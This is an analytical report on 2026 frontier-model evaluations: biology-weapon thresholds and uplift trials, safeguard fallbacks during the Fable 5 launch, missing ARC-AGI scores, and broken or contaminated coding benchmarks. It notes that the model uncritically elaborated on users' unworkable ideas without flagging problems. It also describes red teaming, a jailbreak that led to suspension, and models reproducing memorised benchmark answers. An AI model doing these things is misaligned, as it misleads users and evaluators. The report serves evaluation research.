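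The comparison will also become outdated. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile device, and Irregular is reporting them to the parties responsible. After those parties fix and publish the flaws, a later model's training data could include them. Irregular would then need new challenges, and would have to run Astra on them too for a fair comparison.

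Evaluators can compare models by having them search the same software for unknown flaws at the same time and with the same budget, but this method cannot yet provide a scale that stays fixed for years. If a developer publishes only its model's discoveries, without the number of failed searches or the cost, outsiders can see that the model can find serious flaws but cannot compare it with other models.

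## Biology tests that need human experts and months of time

Hacking tests can run on simulated networks, but tests for biological weapons use written plans and harmless substitutes, and often need people to carry out the tasks and judge the results. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a few dozen specialists in its biology decision for Mythos Preview.

### Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

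Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the definition in place in April 2026, a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support make such a weapon.

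Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it applies the matching safeguards to its strongest models. The CB-2 threshold is still in dispute. Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it on a very literal reading, because they make expert teams more productive. The company instead looked for a much larger effect, like constant access to a world-leading expert, measured against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

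By June, Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold so that a model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new weapons. Mowshowitz objected that this wording excludes other ways a model could help. According to the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, but concluded that it had not crossed CB-2, which would have been much harder to argue under the April wording.

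### Why question sets cannot settle the higher threshold

Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 22%. It also passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two longer virology tasks, with scores of 0.81 and 0.94. These results are consistent with CB-1 ability, but they are weak evidence about CB-2 because the questions have known answers, and a new weapon would require unpublished ideas and good judgement about which of them would work. Testers could not write a reliable answer key for a test of those skills without doing the dangerous research themselves.

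Automatic grading can fail even on narrower tasks. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening. The test's grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work biologically.

### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

Anthropic used three kinds of test with human participants and an automated test that compares the model with people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without one or with a weaker one.

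| Test | Who or what Anthropic tested | Mark for notable ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | More than a dozen specialists | A third of experts, and at least three, give the top rating of 4 | Median 2; no ratings of 4 |
| Virology protocol trial | 12 people with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with only the internet | Average below 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
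| Catastrophic scenario trial | 10 biologists with PhD-level training | One credible plan that the model had substantially improved | None |
| Sequence design | 8 runs of the model, compared with 57 people | Average above the best person | Above three-quarters of the people, below the best |

The red teamers found that Mythos Preview could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. It was worse at separating good ideas from implausible ones, and it often proposed complicated designs instead of simpler, more practical ones. Several experts thought it helped most in areas they knew least about. One warned that this could be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

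In the protocol trial, biologists had 16 hours to write complete laboratory instructions for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. If the errors were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 would give each protocol this chance of containing none:

(1 − 4.3/18)^18 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

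At the Opus 4.6 average of 6.6 errors, the chance of an error-free protocol is about 0.03%, and at Anthropic's mark of 1.8 it is 15%. Making about two fewer errors can therefore make a working protocol many times more likely. Real errors probably cluster, since a careless participant makes several, so error-free protocols would be more common than this calculation suggests.

No participant wrote a complete protocol, but twelve people are too few to rule out occasional success. If 22% of such people could succeed with Mythos Preview, all twelve would still fail about one time in twenty. The comparison between models is also rough. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours.

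In the more open-ended scenario trial, ten participants without weapons expertise used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and outside experts judged the plans. Every plan had critical shortcomings, and graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without flagging the problem. Experts, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. These results support Anthropic's view that the model amplified existing expertise but did not replace it.

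The sequence-design task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. The model received a small set of measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences, predicted how other sequences would perform, and designed new ones. The data were unpublished, so contamination was not a concern. Anthropic considers the skill necessary but insufficient for designing new biological agents, so a low score could help rule out that ability, but Mythos Preview did too well for the result to rule out much.

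The model may also have had too few resources. It had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while people had two to three hours. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources on this task. It recommended giving the model a larger budget or plotting how its score changes with more computing power, much as AISI recommends for hacking tests.

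### Why the human tests used an earlier snapshot

Anthropic's human tests are slow because it has to brief participants, give them days to work, and have experts grade long documents, so it ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. The snapshot was "helpful-only", meaning it lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic relied on automated tests to link this snapshot to the final model, but those tests don't measure the abilities the CB-2 decision depends on. Two snapshots could answer virology questions equally well while one had much better judgement about experiments. Anthropic's results suggest this is a real risk. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on the two long virology tasks (0.79 and 0.81 on one, 0.91 and 0.94 on the other), yet people using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors. The groups were small, and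 the models' scores differed more on the image questions, but similar automated scores are weak evidence that two versions would help people equally.

Later cards show the same difficulty. For Mythos 5, Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only snapshot with the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suspected that the snapshot's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final model's. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so it still considered the results relevant, but with modestly less confidence. If the suspicion was correct, the tests could understate the final model's dangerous abilities, because Anthropic relied on those weaknesses to conclude that the model had not crossed CB-2.

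### The trial with 153 novices

Even a perfect written protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled the production of a harmless virus.

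The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% to 55%), but that difference narrowly missed significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, they would have needed 300 to 400 people in each group for an 80% chance, four or five times as many as they had.

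The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. These results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help and that a very large effect was unlikely.

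The models were old by the time the results appeared. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last part of the trial. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, six days before Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview.

Whether the result applies to a model a year newer depends on what held the novices back. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the small effect in 2025 is poor evidence that they would help equally little. Other obstacles were physical, and better answers may help less with those. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

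How participants used the models was another limit. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. With a more capable model, users might need less skill, or novices might still fail to ask the right questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

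The trial gives a good reason not to infer laboratory success from benchmark scores. Models had already beaten experts on biology benchmarks when it began, and novices still gained little from using them. But the trial can't set an upper limit on how much Mythos-class models help, and because it tested novices, it is much more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2.

### Mythos 5 and the narrowing gap between generalists and specialists

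Anthropic called its June decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than earlier ones. The strongest evidence against the decision came from a harmless exercise in which three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imagined engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

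If the six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's reading that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but it is weak evidence that generalists with the model were better. Because every team had the model, the exercise couldn't measure the specialists' advantage without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas and tended to build on a user's framing without challenging it. Anthropic still kept the stricter biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5, under which Fable passes some requests to an Opus model.

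The outside review agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.1 but criticised its reliance on so few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its biology conclusions before release, though it had done so for some other risks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* said the CB-2 tests had drifted towards "vibe checks" because models kept saturating the formal ones.

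### Mythos 5.2 and the risk of a sudden jump

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's evidence from exercises where people used the model on hard research problems. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

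The time savings are hard to compare across models because the tasks differed. Graders estimated that Mythos 5 saved an average of 72.5 working days on the rice exercise, far more than the newer model saved on its task. The feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2, but Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

He agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below it, since the improvement over earlier models was modest. But he worried that someone would eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic's September card somewhat supports this worry. Better prompts and harnesses had partly corrected the failures in Mythos 5.1, although the model still lacked new ideas even with persistent effort. Red teamers might notice a jump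 in capability already present in the snapshot they tested, but they would miss one that came from later training or from a technique discovered after release.

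## The launch of Claude Fable 5 and the scores that were missing

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, outside testers had benchmarks that could still tell strong models apart, but many could not run them properly. One group would have had to hand over its secret questions to run its test. Others found that a weaker model had done part of the test. Three days after the launch, Anthropic took Fable offline while at least one group was still testing it.

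Most testers had no access to Claude Mythos 5, so they had to work out what a Mythos-class model could do from the version sold to the public.

### The ARC-AGI tests and the 30-day retention rule

With this launch, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those from business customers. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that its safeguards had flagged. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

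The rule conflicted with the testing policy of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid as its answer. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The model sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people new to the game. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

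These tests work only if models have not seen the puzzles before. ARC Prize scores leading models on a "semi-private" set of puzzles that it does not publish but must send to the developer's servers. It therefore requires developers to agree not to keep any of the data. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would post results if it could test the model without giving away the questions.

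One could argue that ARC Prize was too cautious. Anthropic had promised not to train on the data, and the foundation already accepts that some questions may leak. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that developers have fitted their models to the test. Keeping the data on Anthropic's servers for a month might have added little to the risk.

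But a leak would have damaged every later comparison, and an exception for Anthropic would have made it harder to refuse other developers. The refusal was reasonable, though it came at a bad time, because many benchmarks were nearly saturated while ARC-AGI-3 had almost all of its range left. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record score of 1.5%.

The public games were a poor substitute because anyone can train models or design software for them. Zeng and colleagues later reported 99% on the public set, using a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, ran Fable 5 on those where Opus scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. The result reflects the harness and both models, not Fable alone, and ARC Prize has not verified it.

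### When Opus answers for Fable

Fable's safeguards use classifiers, separate AI systems that look for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model and for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or frontier AI development. Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could release Fable sooner.

What happened to a flagged request depended on how the tester reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically and the user saw a notice. Most evaluators used the programming interface, where the request failed unless they had switched on the fallback. Some evaluators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

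One safeguard was harder to detect. At launch, Anthropic altered Fable's abilities on requests about building frontier language models instead of passing those requests to Opus. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes this as silently changing the outputs and notes that Anthropic withdrew the practice within 48 hours, after complaints. Anthropic then used the ordinary fallback for these requests. Anyone who tested Fable on such work in the first two days could have recorded a low score with nothing in the logs to explain it.

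The safeguards triggered much more often on some tests than on others. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable before its release on the ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. It recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was far higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with verifiable results.

| Where Fable 5 was used | Share affected by safeguards |
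|---|---|
| Customer sessions, on average | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 9% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line programming) | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software) | 100% of tasks |

Much of the variation comes from subject matter, since benchmarks contain more advanced science and security work than ordinary conversations do. The length of the tasks probably matters too. If each step has an independent chance q of triggering a classifier, the chance that a task of n steps triggers one at least once is:

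1 − (1 − q)^n

If each step has a 0.5% chance of being interrupted, a 50-step task has a 22% chance of being interrupted at least once. An evaluator who runs long tasks could therefore see many fallbacks even if the classifiers rarely flag individual requests.

On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, Opus took over for the rest of the task. If Fable and Mythos did equally well in the other trials, this fallback caused the whole 3.7-point gap between them and lowered the success rate in the affected trials by about 18 points. Some of the gap could be chance, as the test has only 89 tasks. Still, the safeguards removed most of Fable's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4%.

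Fable has no score on ProgramBench. The benchmark gives a model a compiled program (the form a computer runs) and its documentation. The model must then write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block such work because attackers also take compiled programs apart. Anthropic explained the missing Fable score and reported 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, depending on how many rounds of work each model had.

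Readers can largely infer Fable's missing score. Fable should score close to 79% to 88% with the fallback on, because Opus would do the tasks, and would score about zero with it off. Neither score would measure the ability of the model behind the safeguards, so Anthropic ran the test on Mythos.

### Three scores from the same test

Where the safeguards interrupt only some tasks, evaluators have to decide how to count them. Let f be the share of flagged tasks, a the success rate on the rest, and b the fallback model's success rate on the flagged ones. There are three obvious scores:

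score of the product = (1 − f)a + fb

score on untouched tasks = a

score with refusals counted as failures = (1 − f)a

Suppose Fable solves 90% of unflagged tasks and Opus solves 60% of flagged ones. The table gives the three scores when 8% of tasks are flagged, as in Artificial Analysis's index, and when 35% are flagged, as in Agents' Last Exam.

| Scoring method | 8% flagged | 35% flagged |
|---|---|---|
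| Product, with fallback answers | 87.6% | 79.5% |
| Untouched tasks only | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Refusals counted as failures | 82.8% | 58.5% |

The product score measures how often customers will get a correct answer if they use the fallback. Artificial Analysis used this method and gave Fable 64.9 on its index, the highest score of any model and about five points above the best from another company. Mowshowitz favoured it too, arguing that if a request goes to Opus, Opus's answer is what the product can do. He also wanted Anthropic to publish scores for both Mythos and Fable on every test, along with how often the safeguards triggered.

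A blended score makes Fable look more like Opus than it is, because Opus answers the flagged tasks and Fable's lead can come only from the rest. Artificial Analysis found Fable more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. Opus had answered 9% of the tasks, so Fable's lead on the other 91% was probably at least 7 / 0.91 ≈ 7.7 points. If 35% had been flagged, a seven-point lead overall would imply a lead of nearly eleven points on the tasks Fable answered itself.

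The score on tasks the classifiers left untouched comes closest to measuring Fable itself. But these tasks are not a random sample, because the classifiers remove whole subjects. A model could score higher only because the safeguards removed the hardest tasks. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing all models on the same untouched tasks.

Agents' Last Exam made such a comparison. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over part of the work, which brought Fable's composite score down to 22.0%. Fable therefore came second to GPT-5.5 by either method, although it had led Artificial Analysis's index.

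The published figures are not quite consistent. A composite of 22.0% from pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% would require about 15% of the tasks to have been diverted, not 35%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted refusals differently. A reader who knows only the composite cannot tell how much each model contributed to it.

By default, developers using the programming interface got Fable without the fallback. Counting refusals as failures shows how it performs in that setup. Vals AI, another testing company, published this score alongside the product score. The two were almost the same on its overall index, at 74.92% and 75.14%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

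The two GPQA scores also imply that the classifiers caught between about 38% and 44% of the questions. Fable must have answered at least 55.56% itself, which sets the upper limit, and Opus correctly answered another 37.6%, which sets the lower limit. The drop to 94th place is therefore almost no evidence of how much science Fable knows.

The same method is right for testing safeguards. To show that its safeguards stopped Fable from helping with hacking, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests with the fallback off. Fable made no progress, which in this case counts as a success for the safeguards.

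The three methods give only a range for the model's score without safeguards, which is the score that matters most for judging whether it is dangerous. In the worked example with 8% flagged, the underlying model would solve between 82.8% and 90.8% of all tasks, depending on how many of the flagged ones it solved. With 35% flagged, the range is 58.5% to 93.5%. To measure dangerous ability, testers need access to Mythos.

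The Batch's article also notes that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so the product's score can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic expected to make them narrower after the launch, which would send fewer harmless questions to Opus. Someone testing later might then get a higher score and mistake it for an improvement in the model. Evaluators can guard against this by recording the test date and the share of tasks the classifiers flagged.

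### Withdrawn after three days

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models. Mowshowitz reports that the US government forced the suspension after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic had reported that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, but it had also warned that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

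Epoch AI had scores from FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, but could not finish its other tests because of the suspension. It still put Fable at the top of its capability index, though Mowshowitz pointed out that the estimate relied substantially on mathematics. If Fable was unusually good at mathematics compared with its other skills, the index would have overrated it until more scores came in.

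Artificial Analysis had a complete set of scores because Anthropic had given it access before the launch. Evaluators without early access could not finish. Three days would also have been far too short for METR to measure a time horizon.

Anthropic later restored both models. The notice on its launch page states no date or conditions for their return, so the page doesn't show how long testers had to wait. While the models were offline, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the launch results or investigate an odd score.

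### The ARC-AGI scores that came later

ARC-AGI scores for Mythos-class models did eventually appear, though not all of them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the following:

| Model | Release date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% | — |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 97.5% | 90.0% | — |
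| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

ARC Prize cannot have published its scores for Fable 5 on the date shown beside it, because the foundation had declined to test the model at launch. If ARC Prize kept to its policy, Anthropic must have exempted the later tests from the 30-day rule.

These scores are weak evidence of how far ahead Fable 5 was in June. Ten entries on the list share the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer separates the best models. On ARC-AGI-2, Fable 5 scores slightly below models released about a month later.

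ARC-AGI-3 would have been much more informative, but Fable 5 still has no verified score on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, according to ARC Prize, Fable-class models reached around 20%. But the same article gives GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as the record before Opus 5, so the 20% was presumably not an official result. Fable 5 may therefore have been tested on the games, even though there is a dash where its score would be.

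Fable 5.2's 97.72% is the first ARC-AGI-3 score listed for a Mythos-class model. By then GPT-6 had scored 99.95%. The benchmark, which had been too sensitive to share with Anthropic five months earlier, was now too close to saturation to separate the leading models.

A later model's score is also a poor replacement for the missing one, because developers learn the format of a new test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize published the format of ARC-AGI-3, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found no statistically significant difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 on that benchmark. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the result did not rule out broader gains in reasoning, since Opus 5 had improved across Witness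 as a whole. Ning agreed that there were broader gains but thought they were far smaller than the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

Different testing conditions make the list even harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that ARC Prize's set-up had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

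ARC Prize now has two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a standard one used for every company and one that uses the developer's own tools for managing a long task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% with the standard harness, far below the 99.95% on the results list. Some of the rise from Opus 5's 30.16% may therefore come from a change of harness rather than a better model.

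### Opus 5 and the short testing window

Opus 5 was also missing a score. ARC Prize tested it at High and Max effort but ran ARC-AGI-3 only at High. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows a dash for the Max result and gives the short testing window as the reason. This follows the foundation's policy of explaining why it has omitted an effort level.

Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at Max effort and 88.3% at High, so it might also have done better at Max on ARC-AGI-3. But more effort doesn't always help. Opus 5's ARC-AGI-1 score was the same at both settings, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 did best at high effort, not maximum, on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Opus 5's 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 came from one setting, so its best score across all settings is at least that high.

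The overall results list omits this explanation. Its single row for Opus 5 combines the Max scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with the High score for ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only that row would assume all three came from the same setting.

### What a blank cell means

The summary table in Anthropic's June system card has separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only four of its 26 rows give a score for both. The two models' scores are within half a point of each other on three of those rows and 3.7 points apart on the fourth, Terminal-Bench. According to a note, Fable's scores include answers from Opus 4.8, but the table does not explain each missing value. It uses dashes for most of them and leaves a few cells empty, without stating any difference between the two.

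Sometimes the missing score exists elsewhere in the card. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading complex business documents, the table shows 29.8% for Fable and a dash for Mythos. Further on, Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 72.7% without tools. The figures are so far apart largely because Surge AI, which made the test and ran it on Fable, counted an answer as correct only if it met every condition, while Anthropic counted the share of conditions met. Anthropic also could not reproduce Surge's numbers. A dash was better than putting the two figures side by side, but a short note explaining it would have helped.

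ARC-AGI has no row in the table and no section in the card. This omission is harder to notice than a blank cell, because a reader has to know that the test exists and that developers often report it.

Missing results can also be counted as wrong answers. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, if a model fails to produce all its answers, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. A low score might then reflect timeouts or requests that a safeguard blocked, as well as actual mistakes. The leaderboard also marks results as "preview" when they are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing.

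Cost is another possible reason for a missing score. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, and its leaderboard is supposed to leave out systems that cost more. Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit on ARC-AGI-3, which led the foundation to plan a maximum cost per game. The foundation still published GPT-6 Astra's result from the standard harness, even though the run cost $26,000, so a missing score for an expensive model doesn't necessarily mean it went over the limit.

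A missing score with no stated reason is not evidence that a model did badly. It is more suspicious when the developer ran the test and chose which results to publish, because the developer has an interest in leaving out low scores. But ARC Prize, not Anthropic, decided not to test Fable 5, and it did so before it had any results. The score was missing at launch because of Anthropic's retention rule, so its absence is not evidence of how well Fable 5 would have done.

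## Coding benchmarks withdrawn because of faulty or leaked questions

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had solved about 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. A month later OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so Fable 5 had apparently been credited with solving some of the broken ones.

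### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each SWE-bench task begins with a real report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project on GitHub. The model gets the text of the report and the project's code from before the developers addressed it, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

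The project's developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works equally well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the code-checking tool Pylint. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A model that solves the problem but gives the function any other name fails.

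The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew on 12 Python projects. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of its problems, and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI later built SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger code changes. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* states that it has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

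The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

Most of the faulty tasks had tests like Pylint's, which accept only one way of writing the fix. Others tested for things the bug report never mentioned. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the model was graded on all three although it was told about only one.

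OpenAI also found that the answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for at least some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word.

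On 23 February OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published on 8 July, describes how the company checked all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of those 286. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five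 engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249 (34.1%).

The faults were of four main kinds:

- tests that demand a particular implementation the prompt does not specify;
- prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce;
- tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass;
- prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The noise ceiling is the highest score a benchmark can meaningfully record, given its broken tasks. OpenAI's post gives only the share of broken tasks, but the ceiling follows by subtraction:

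noise ceiling = 100% − share of broken tasks

The ceiling is 72.6% by the agents' count, 65.9% by the engineers' count, and 70% by OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30%. The true ceiling could be lower, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It published the audit just as it was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported, and a rival's model had one of the best scores on the benchmark. The audit seems careful, but outsiders cannot check its verdicts on individual tasks because OpenAI did not publish them for either benchmark, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

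### How a model can score above the noise ceiling

The highest score OpenAI cites for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the agents are right that only 531 tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little. These tasks raise scores, so they should not be counted as lowering the ceiling. Insufficient testing was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' for 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the calculation raises the ceiling to about 75% or 77%, still below 80.3%.

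The rest of the gap must come from tasks with unfair tests or prompts, and a model can pass those too. A programmer who knows a project's naming conventions might guess the name that a hidden test requires. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measures the effect of such hidden requirements on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of the code whose tests needed an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. These unstated requirements made tasks much harder, but models still passed in about a fifth of runs.

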